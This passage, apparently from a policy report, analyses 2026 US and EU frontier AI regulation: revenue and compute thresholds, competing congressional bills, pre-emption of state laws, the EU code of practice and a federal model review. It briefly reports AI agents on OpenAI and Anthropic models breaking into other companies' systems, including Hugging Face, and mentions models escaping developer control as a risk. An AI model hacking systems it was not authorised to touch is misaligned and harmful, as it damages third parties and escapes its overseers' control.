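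Illinois has since enacted SB 315. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), all three state laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The institute, a conservative think tank usually wary of regulation, considers mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Ziosi and colleagues expect California's choices about how to carry out SB 53 to affect AI governance well outside the state. The law's wording has already done so. It defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, and the main federal bill of July 2026 used the same figures. A definition written for one purpose has become the convenient starting point for the next, as the FCC's early technical standards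 did.

### One developer on each side of the line

Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced that federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, with several co-sponsors, including Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The bill uses thresholds to divide companies into three tiers, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office. Any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if, over the past 36 months, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The very large tier begins at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, and a company must again meet both thresholds. Each higher tier adds duties to those of the tier below.

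Suppose two start-ups, Aster and Birch, have each trained a frontier model and spent $1.2 billion on development over three years. Aster has earned $45 million in that time and Birch $55 million. The last column covers Anthropic, which took in more than $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

| Under the July bill | Aster | Birch | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a report on each new frontier model | yes | yes | yes |
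| Report critical safety incidents | yes | yes | yes |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | no | yes | yes |
| Register, and pay for a yearly independent audit | no | yes | yes |
| Report catastrophic risks, including from internal use | no | yes | yes |
| Ongoing assessment by a licensed outside body | no | no | yes |
| Commerce can suspend a model in an emergency | yes | yes | yes |

Suppose the framework, the audit and the staff to deal with them cost Birch $6 million a year. That would be a third of its annual revenue of about $18 million, but only 1.5% of the $400 million it spends each year, which comes mostly from investors. A company that can raise $1.2 billion can probably raise a little more, so the cost would be unlikely to drive Birch out of the market. The burden on Anthropic would be smaller relative to its revenue. Even if its outside assessment cost $60 million, ten times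 as much as Birch's whole programme, that would be only about 0.1% of its revenue at the third-quarter rate.

The fines are more lopsided, because the maximum is $1 million a day whatever the size of the company. If Birch left a faulty framework uncorrected for 90 days, the maximum fine would be $90 million, which is about five times its annual revenue and about 0.13% of Anthropic's. SB 1047 avoided this problem by tying the fine to what the company had spent on computing for the model.

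The deadlines also favour companies that are already large. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a developer to publish its framework and hire an auditor within a year of enactment or within 90 days of becoming large, whichever is later. Companies that are large at enactment would therefore have a year to comply, while one that became large two years later would have 90 days. Yandle treated easier terms for existing businesses as a clue that incumbents had helped to write a rule. Here there is also an ordinary explanation, because the regulator would need the first 180 days to write the requirements, and a growing company can anticipate crossing the threshold.

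A company with $4.9 billion in three-year revenue falls below the upper threshold and avoids the outside assessment. Anthropic earned almost that much in the first quarter of 2026 alone, so a challenger with similar success would soon lose the exemption.

### The case for thresholds and the case against them

Supporters of the July bill presented its thresholds as protection for small companies. Rep. Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, told Ripon Advance (*Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026) that the bill dealt with "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models". He added that small firms could spend their time on new technology rather than red tape. The fixed-cost objection does not apply to companies that never reach a threshold.

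Andreessen Horowitz objected to SB 53 on the ground that a rule on how companies develop models could still squeeze out start-ups and entrench the biggest firms. The law's revenue line weakens this objection, since a start-up below it has only a few duties, and those only if it trains a very large model. The objection makes more sense for a start-up trying to become a serious competitor, which must cross every threshold as it grows. Investors pay for the chance that Aster will one day be as big as Anthropic, and the future cost of compliance lowers the value of that chance even if the rule spares Aster today. On the figures above, that cost is small, but it would be much larger under a licence that officials could refuse.

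A threshold's reach also changes even if nobody amends it. If better chips cut the price of computing by three quarters, the $140 million run would cost $35 million, and companies that no one considers leaders would start to exceed 10²⁶ operations. Better training methods have the opposite effect and strengthen Newsom's objection, because they let developers match the capability of an older frontier model with far less computing power.

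The July bill let the regulator correct only one of these drifts, because the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the thresholds but not lower them. The same section required the official to set each threshold so that it covered the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. If a dangerous model turned up at 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the official could not have lowered the threshold to cover its developer. This limit would not obviously benefit large incumbents, since it keeps small challengers exempt, but it would leave the public exposed to the risk.

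A revenue test creates a different gap, because some AI companies raise billions of dollars before they sell anything. The Great American AI Act of June 2026, the discussion draft that preceded July's FRONTIER Act, left out such companies altogether. It defined a frontier developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue, while California and New York apply a revenue test only to large developers, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes. The July bill removed that condition from the lowest tier. For the large tier, the June draft had required more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, and the July bill replaced this with $50 million plus the spending test. These revisions extended the thresholds' reach. Rep. Scott Peters, a Democratic supporter, credited "researchers, experts,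 and civil society advocates", not companies, with improving the draft, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte.

A laboratory that had spent $3 billion but had no product or revenue would still have been exempt from most duties, and would have had to file only the reports that Aster must file.

The July text also left unclear whether a company that adapted an open-weight model would become a frontier developer. It added the computing power of the original training run to that of any later fine-tuning, the extra training that suits a model to a particular job. On a broad reading, a start-up that fine-tuned another company's very large model might therefore have qualified. Its duties would have been light, but many companies could have been affected. SB 1047 had dealt with this problem through its $10 million minimum.

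### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed in 2026

By mid-2026 the leading companies were publishing their own plans for federal law, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic asked for the licence that Altman had proposed three years earlier. OpenAI's framework centred on a compulsory pre-release test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models. But under this plan CAISI could not stop a release, and a developer could go ahead if the test was not finished by a deadline.

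The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the framework, pointed out that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's staff and tools. Since there were about five frontier developers to examine, the institute thought the government might do the job faster and more independently than a new private industry of assessors. The framework also kept companies liable for severe harms, with no blanket exemption for those that had taken the test.

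A test of this kind would give OpenAI little protection from rivals, because they would face the same deadline and CAISI could not turn them away either. It would benefit a leading company mainly by taking the place of a stricter rule.

Anthropic modelled its Advanced AI Framework, published in June, on the way governments test aircraft, where a regulator must certify a new type of airliner before it can carry passengers. In October Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had given to members of Congress, and a spokesperson said that it represented the framework's proposals. Unlike aviation rules, the draft put the burden of proof on the government. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than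 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Registered evaluators would examine developers periodically, and the draft would displace some state laws.

In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) wrote that the draft read like business interests winning out over safety, was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and arguably made it harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. The July FRONTIER Act shared part of that weakness. It also required an imminent risk, and it made its own emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a model on that ground. Provisional orders would have lapsed after 45 days and final orders after 90, unless the Commerce Secretary made a new finding. Either bill might have ruled out the export controls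 that Commerce used against Anthropic's newest models that June, depending on the reason officials gave for them.

The leak shows what Anthropic wanted, but not that Congress followed the draft. The draft's overlap with the July bill is poor evidence of influence, because both use the same language from California. The December bills were stricter than Anthropic's draft on state laws, and two were much stricter on releases.

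Critics had already urged legislators not to rely on the companies. In September Noah (2026) argued in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI, because of the danger of regulatory capture. The same day Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations wrote to the leaders of the Senate, asking for binding government safety standards with compulsory independent audits, and for states to be allowed to go further. Senator Adam Schiff of California was more welcoming. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) was glad that the biggest companies were "clamoring for regulation". He thought independent monitors inside the companies were one of the most promising suggestions, and wanted a law to require them of every company.

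Such a law would raise rivals' costs if the leading companies were the only ones that already had monitors. A legislator who thought the monitors worked would also want one, because voluntary monitoring leaves out the companies that need it most.

### The bills of December 2026

On 2 December, Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. Trahan also had a revised FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

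| | FRONTIER Act, July | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Trahan (D) | Schiff (D) | Jacobs (D), Maloy (R), Beyer (D) |
| Who evaluates | licensed private bodies | private bodies | private bodies | government staff inside the companies |
| Control over release | emergency orders | government may block dangerous models | approval needed before release | models must meet federal standards; government may block |
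| Stronger state laws | barred on three subjects | stay in force | stay in force | stay in force |

The MONITOR Act is the closest to what Altman asked for in 2023. Its approvals are only partly comparable to radio licences. When one station received a clear channel, other stations could not use it, and the station could expect to keep it. Approving one company's AI model does not use up anything that a rival needs. The Act also applies to each model, so a leading company would have to win approval again with every release.

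A licence could still entrench leaders through delay. If approval took two months, Birch, which spends about $33 million a month, would spend some $67 million before it could sell its new model. Anthropic would also wait, but it could keep selling its existing model. If the evaluators had too few staff, the companies they knew best might get through first, even if nobody intended it. But the leader would also lose months in which it would have been ahead, and any competitor the rule does not cover would gain time. Which effect is larger depends mostly on how long approval takes and whether foreign developers must also apply.

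The draft SAFE AI Act would have the widest effects. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before release and before internal use. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. CAISI could also require companies to set and follow limits on how fast they increase capabilities or development resources. Hashim and colleagues noted that this power would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

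Limits on growth could protect the leaders more than any audit. Suppose the leading company uses ten times as much computing power as its challenger, and the rule lets each company double its use every year. After three years both use eight times as much as before, and the leader is still ten times larger. A ceiling on each company's total computing power would let the challenger catch up, because the leader would have to stop at the ceiling while the challenger kept growing. The draft would give CAISI broad enough power to choose either kind of rule.

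The SAFE AI Act would give officials emergency powers almost at once, but most of its other measures would not begin for 18 months. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, Beyer said the sponsors were still asking experts and safety leaders for advice on the text. The delay would give every company time to prepare, and those that dislike the bill time to change it.

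### Pre-emption

Companies can also try to influence which government makes the rules. A federal law can set minimum standards and let states add stricter ones, or it can pre-empt state law, so that states cannot go further. A company's gain from pre-emption depends on what Congress puts in place of the state law. If Congress puts in nothing, the company escapes regulation altogether, which is the corrosive kind of capture that Carpenter and Moss described.

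The first attempts came close to that. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield companies from state AI laws if they worked with the federal government voluntarily. In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year bar on state AI regulation, with no federal safety law to replace it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the bar "too blunt", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, and urged Congress to make developers disclose their testing and publish plans for reducing risk. The Senate removed the bar by 99 votes to 1. A second attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed in December.

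President Trump had meanwhile demanded "one Federal Standard". In December he followed this with an executive order that called for a minimally burdensome national framework (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but in this one Trump promised action against the "most onerous and excessive" state laws and argued that 50 different sets of rules were especially hard on start-ups (Ropes & Gray, 2026, *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push*).

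That argument has some force for state laws that apply to every business that uses AI, but it does not fit the California and New York laws on frontier developers. Their main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so the largest companies would save the most from ending the patchwork. A start-up could benefit from pre-emption of these laws only if it had already trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and even then it would save little. This mismatch between the stated purpose of pre-emption and the companies that gain from it is a better reason for suspicion than the lobbying totals.

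The White House's 2026 policy framework was more selective. According to Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*, it would let states keep their general laws on matters such as child protection and fraud, and rules for their own use of AI. Obernolte then spent months looking for a Democrat to join a pre-emption bill, and the Institute for Law & AI reports that Trahan agreed partly because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. Their June draft offered federal safety rules in exchange for three years of pre-emption, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft's wording could displace all three state laws on frontier developers. A safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers, and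 the conservative Republican Chip Roy called pre-emption a "non-starter".

The July bill narrowed the clause. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that the June draft had covered AI development in general, while the new version covered only transparency about catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's office said openly in its summary that the clause was aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws.

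The rules that this version would have put in place of state laws did not clearly favour the companies. Its main duties applied to developers with far lower revenue than SB 53's do, if they spent enough, and it required yearly audits, which SB 53 does not. Fines would have accumulated daily. State attorneys general could have enforced the federal law themselves, even if a federal agency neglected it. But states would have lost the power to pass stricter rules on those three subjects if the technology became more dangerous than Congress expected.

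The bargain did not hold. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted to override state laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and give the government power to block models. By December all three leading bills left stronger state laws in force. Jacobs described the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy, a Republican from Utah, wanted room for her state to write safeguards of its own. Hashim and colleagues called the change a remarkable shift in what was politically acceptable. Pre-emption had been Leading the Future's main demand, and a year and a half of pressure from the White House and much of the industry had not produced a law.

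The change may make a federal law harder to pass. Obernolte, who had wanted pre-emption from the start, did not sponsor the revised FRONTIER Act, though Trahan was still talking to him. Large developers also have less reason to support a federal law that adds to their state duties instead of replacing them. If Congress passes nothing, they must still obey the three state laws but avoid licences and federal evaluators, so the companies that opposed regulation in 2024 lose little by waiting.

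## The European code for general-purpose AI models

While Congress was still debating, the European Union adopted a binding law, the AI Act of 2024. It puts duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different jobs, like the models behind ChatGPT. The act covers any company that puts such a model on the European market, wherever the company is established, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Companies can show they comply by signing a code of practice, which contains much of the detail. The leading AI companies lobbied for weaker rules on models, as did two European start-ups trying to catch up with them.

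### How the Act came to cover models

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in 2021. The draft regulated AI by use, banning a few uses, putting strict duties on "high-risk" ones such as recruitment and policing, and leaving most others alone. A model that could write job adverts, poems or phishing emails did not fit this scheme. By 2022 legislators were considering whether to treat some general-purpose systems as high-risk whatever people used them for.

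OpenAI tried to prevent this. In September 2022 it sent officials a seven-page paper, which Perrigo obtained through freedom of information requests and reported on in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023). OpenAI argued that GPT-3, a predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT, was not high-risk by itself. It asked legislators to drop an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if people could mistake its output for human work. The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not contain the amendment. OpenAI said it had commented at policymakers' request.

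In May 2023, Sam Altman proposed to the US Senate that the most capable AI models should require a licence. The same month, he said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, but he soon withdrew the threat. The two positions are compatible, since the European amendment would also have covered weaker models. But Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now complained that OpenAI boasted about its safety measures and then refused to let legislators make them a minimum standard.

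Google and Microsoft had made the same argument as OpenAI against the high-risk label, and the conservative legislator Axel Voss thought the label would cover many harmless activities. Parliament settled on a separate category, "foundation models", which OpenAI supported. Developers of these models would have to assess foreseeable risks and publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on.

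The large companies had far more access to officials than anyone else. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023 (*Byte by byte*, 2023). Of these, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Meta sent national governments a 134-page document with its own wording for dozens of articles. Few other groups could have produced such a document, so Meta had the kind of advantage Wagner described in American rulemaking.

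### The start-ups and three governments

The French start-up Mistral, founded in April 2023, had about 20 employees and had raised €105 million when negotiators began to settle the final text. Cédric O, its co-founder and adviser, had told a technology conference in 2022, when he was a French minister, that "we need more regulation". He now wrote that the planned rules would in practice prohibit European language models. The French ethics authority had barred him from lobbying his former colleagues in government.

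Aleph Alpha met with German ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024). In its lobbying papers, the company asked the government to regulate applications of AI but not the models themselves, and the government adopted this position.

On 9 November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed any rules for foundation models, and Parliament's representatives walked out of the meeting two hours early. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributed the governments' sudden reversal to pressure from national AI companies. The three governments then proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reported that the codes would at first carry no penalties. Fortune (2023)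 pointed out that under this plan the law could have covered the ChatGPT app but not GPT-4, the model underneath it. The plan, meant to help European companies, would therefore also have helped OpenAI, the market leader.

Corporate Europe Observatory suspects that this was deliberate, and says that the large American companies lobbied less towards the end because Mistral was doing their "dirty work". In February 2024 Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a €15 million investment, and Green legislators asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had acted as a front. No published document shows that it did. Mistral had its own reasons to oppose the rules, and Microsoft and Google disagreed about what the rules should be. In October 2023 Microsoft asked for rules that covered only the most capable models, while Google wanted negotiators to reject a special tier for them.

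Negotiators reached a deal in December after 36 hours of talks. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, though developers of open-weight models under a free licence are exempt from some of the documentation requirements. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

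This threshold is a tenth of the American one, and reaching it in a training run would have cost about $14 million at 2024 chip prices. Corporate Europe Observatory wrote in early 2024 that only GPT-4 was above it. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the Act "perfectly manageable", and Aleph Alpha's founder said it was fine. The threshold favoured these start-ups only briefly. More than 30 models had passed it by May 2026, according to a count by the research group Epoch AI, as reported by Tech Jacks Solutions.

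The start-ups' influence is better documented than that of most companies in the American cases. Stanislas Polu, whose French start-up Dust was also invited to dinner with President Macron, wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and seen Macron make an announcement based on it the next. But the governments also wanted national AI industries for their own reasons, and they did not get self-regulation, since the Act kept binding duties and fines. By Carpenter and Moss's test, this was weak capture at most, and the firms responsible were challengers.

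### Writing the code

The Act called for a code of practice to explain its duties in detail. In September 2024 the Commission appointed thirteen outside experts to write it. They led four working groups. One covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered risk assessment, technical safeguards and company governance for the most capable models. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on safeguards. Companies commented on the experts' drafts, whereas in the 1940s the radio industry had staffed its own planning board.

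They did not all comment on equal terms. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, written with the German group LobbyControl, reported that the Commission had approved nearly 400 organisations to take part. Model developers, about half of them American, also had exclusive workshops with the chairs. The other 350 or so submitted written questions before meetings, voted on them through an app and could not unmute themselves. They did not receive minutes of the developers' workshops. Civil society groups got a workshop of their own only after the third draft, when they heard that only minor changes were still possible.

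Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, reports the Commission's reply that nobody had been favoured and that everyone could take part in the same way. The separate workshops are hard to reconcile with that statement. There was a practical reason to hold them, since the developers knew best how they tested their models, but not to withhold the minutes. In January, Google had made the opposite complaint to the Commission, that other groups heavily outnumbered developers, which was true of the membership list.

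The largest changes came between the second draft, of December 2024, and the third, of March 2025.

| Subject | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | developers must assess the risk | on a list of risks for "potential consideration" |
| Data sets bought or taken from others | check them for copyright problems | make "reasonable efforts" to obtain information |
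| Output that infringes copyright | prohibited uses of the model | make "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk |

Google and Microsoft had used identical words to ask for the first change, which is close to the evidence Carpenter and Moss call for. The companies also had a legal argument. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to the most capable models, and small models can discriminate too.

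Several legislators who had negotiated the Act, including Brando Benifei, expressed "grave concern" to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible (ANSA, *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech*, 2025). They said the assessment of some systemic risks had "suddenly become entirely voluntary" (De La Feld, *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry*, 2025). Reporters Without Borders left the process in protest. The European Writers' Council complained to Virkkunen about short deadlines and said it had difficulty finding allies because it could not get a list of participants.

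The Commission had also hired three outside bodies to support the drafting. One was Wavestone, a French consultancy that helped companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant and won a Microsoft partner award while it worked on the code. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman over conflicts of interest. People involved said the consultants organised meetings and summarised written comments. Summaries can influence drafters who have no time to read hundreds of submissions, but nobody has shown that these were slanted.

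The companies' best bargaining tool was that they could refuse to sign. A voluntary code rejected by the main developers would have been an embarrassment. Meta threatened to stay out, and Google cast doubt on taking part. One civil society participant thought the Commission would give the companies just enough to get their signatures. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a few leading American companies got privileged access again in the last weeks. The US government had also written to the Commission to oppose the code.

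When the Commission published the code in July 2025, the industry association CCIA Europe still called it a disproportionate burden in its statement *AI Act* (2025). Virkkunen described the code as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", according to AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

### Who signed, and what they gained

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Aleph Alpha signed the code. Mistral signed although its founder had joined other European executives that summer in an open letter asking the EU to delay the Act (BeBeez). Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said some of the code's measures went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. TechInformed found no Chinese companies on the list.

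Companies must obey the Act whether or not they sign the code, but those that refuse must prove their compliance in some other way. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, also expected them to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. But the law firm Mishcon de Reya noted in *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025) that signing does not create a legal presumption that a company complies.

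### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents and access to models, order a company to reduce risks, and withdraw a model from the market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of revenue, 3% would be about $2 billion, while California's law allows $1 million per violation. The €15 million figure is harder on small developers, since it would be 30% of annual turnover for a company that takes in €50 million.

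The European Commission calls its private technical discussions with developers the "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for when those discussions fail. The AI Office was quick to use them, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 developers, with the copyright questions aimed mainly at companies that had stayed out of the voluntary talks.

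Leading companies that signed the code still came under investigation. In July, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman said in September that developers should "get their house in order" and that officials could recall models in extreme cases. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by October the AI Office was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other companies, although lawyers disagreed over how far the Act reached.

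The AI Office has a small staff for this work. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that the office had 145 people in July, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff.

A law to simplify the Act took effect a few days before enforcement began. It postponed many duties on high-risk uses to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), but left the main duties on general-purpose models in place. LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EUs roll back of digital rights* blames large technology companies for the wider package of changes, but its evidence is a comparison of the Commission's proposals with the companies' lobbying positions, which cannot show that the companies caused the changes.

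The new law also made the AI Office the only supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own model, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains. OpenAI therefore deals with one regulator for both ChatGPT and the model behind it, while a start-up that builds a similar chatbot on OpenAI's model generally answers to national authorities. The change gives large developers a small advantage, though it also puts them under the officials who know their models best.

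### Do the duties favour the largest developers?

The safety chapter asks companies to do much of what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already doing. They had published safety frameworks, tested their models for dangerous abilities and employed staff to do both. A challenger that uses more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model has to build such a programme, and the Act, unlike the California and New York laws, has no revenue threshold. The code does let small and medium-sized companies comply in simpler ways. No company is known to have abandoned a model or left Europe because of the safety chapter, so the idea that it entrenches established firms is still a prediction.

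The public gains something when a voluntary promise becomes a duty, because a company that drops it then risks a fine. But the companies whose agents broke into other firms' systems in 2026 had signed the code. If the chapter mostly records what companies were already doing, it will make people safer only if the AI Office checks their work and asks for more.

The companies fought hardest over duties that did not match what they already did. Stanford researchers found in 2023 that developers rarely disclosed adequate information about their data and computing power, and scored especially badly on copyrighted data and energy use. One participant in the drafting said industry's resistance to outside testing was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". xAI accepted the safety chapter but rejected the copyright and transparency chapters.

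Energy reporting may be another example. In 2023 Google, Microsoft and Meta all objected to reporting the environmental impact of their models. The final Act requires developers to keep records of the energy they use, but the code allegedly exempts them in some circumstances. In February 2026 the European Ombudswoman opened an inquiry into the possible discrepancy after a complaint from a member of the European Parliament, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*. An exemption from keeping records would save work for every developer and would not keep out rivals.

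## The unpublished federal review of new AI models

The United States also began to review AI models in 2026. The White House has shown the detailed rules only to companies it chose, whereas critics of the European code could read its drafts. The review is officially voluntary, but within four weeks of President Trump's order creating it, officials had forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest models and persuaded OpenAI to limit a launch.

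### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Section 3 of the order (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, which handles electronic spying and code-breaking) and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to prepare a test and a framework.

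The test is a classified benchmark of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The NSA director, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model passes the threshold that makes it a "covered frontier model". This avoids Governor Newsom's objection to the Californian bill, because coverage depends on a model's hacking ability rather than its size. A company can measure how much computing power it has used, but it learns its score on a secret test only if officials tell it. The order lets officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate".

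Officials were to design the framework "with AI developers". Under it, a company can ask whether a model it is developing is covered and give the government access to the model for up to 30 days. The company can also help choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early, mainly to protect critical infrastructure.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners. News reports often describe them as 30 days before public release. Suppose a company finishes a model on 1 September and gives the government the full 30 days. Trusted partners get it on 1 October, and if they have it to themselves for a month, the public gets it in November. Birch, the imaginary start-up, would again spend about $67 million while it waited. An earlier draft that Trump declined to sign allowed the government 90 days, which would have doubled that amount.

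Section 3 also rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. According to Just Security, an online law and policy journal, Trump could not lawfully have created one without a statute. The order gives nobody a right to sue under it, so a company that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model needs another legal ground to challenge the result. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that the order rejected approving AI models the way the government approves medicines, but set up the kind of test a compulsory system would need.

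### The releases of June and July

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, the version of the same model that the company had released to the public. The new framework did not yet exist.

| Date in 2026 | Company | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Anthropic | Commerce applied export controls, and the public lost access to Fable 5 |
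| 26 June | OpenAI | at the government's request, released GPT-5.6 only to a small group |
| 8 July | OpenAI | Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch |
| 9 July | OpenAI | released GPT-5.6 widely |
| 21 July | Google | announced that the government had received its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release |

The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called the first of these a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable 5. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. A company cannot easily check every user's citizenship, which may be why the restriction on foreigners ended access for everyone.

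According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, export law is a strained basis for the decision. The theory depends on outputs that a foreign user might get the model to produce. Those outputs do not exist yet, and the Commerce bureau that runs the controls has said that potential access does not count as release. Commerce could in principle have put the models on its list of controlled items instead. But a Biden-era rule would have created the entry covering model weights (a model's trained parameters), and the Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025.

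Forlini (2026) reports in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Anthropic's models returned after the company worked with the government to strengthen their security. OpenAI avoided a ban by agreeing to wait. It told customers that it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request and had told the government who would take part. Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an assessment by the geopolitical risk firm Stratfor, described the federal government as vetting the recipients and warned that such limits could help Chinese competitors.

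The Center for American Progress argues that the controls on Anthropic worked as a threat to every other developer and in practice created a licensing system. The dates and Altman's disappointment support the argument, although OpenAI may also have preferred a short delay (it lasted 13 days) to a public quarrel with the government.

Neither decision looks like capture by the company concerned, since both companies lost time they could have spent selling their models. The decisions still show how unpublished criteria can distort competition without any lobbying. Officials forced one company's models off the market and asked another to delay. They may have had a good technical reason, such as a weakness they had found in Fable 5's safeguards. But the Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic since February over the department's attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk", and that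 dispute reached the federal courts. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right without knowing what standard officials applied. The Center for American Progress also warns that a president could block one company's model while clearing that of a rival in which his family has invested, though it does not claim this has happened.

### The framework of August

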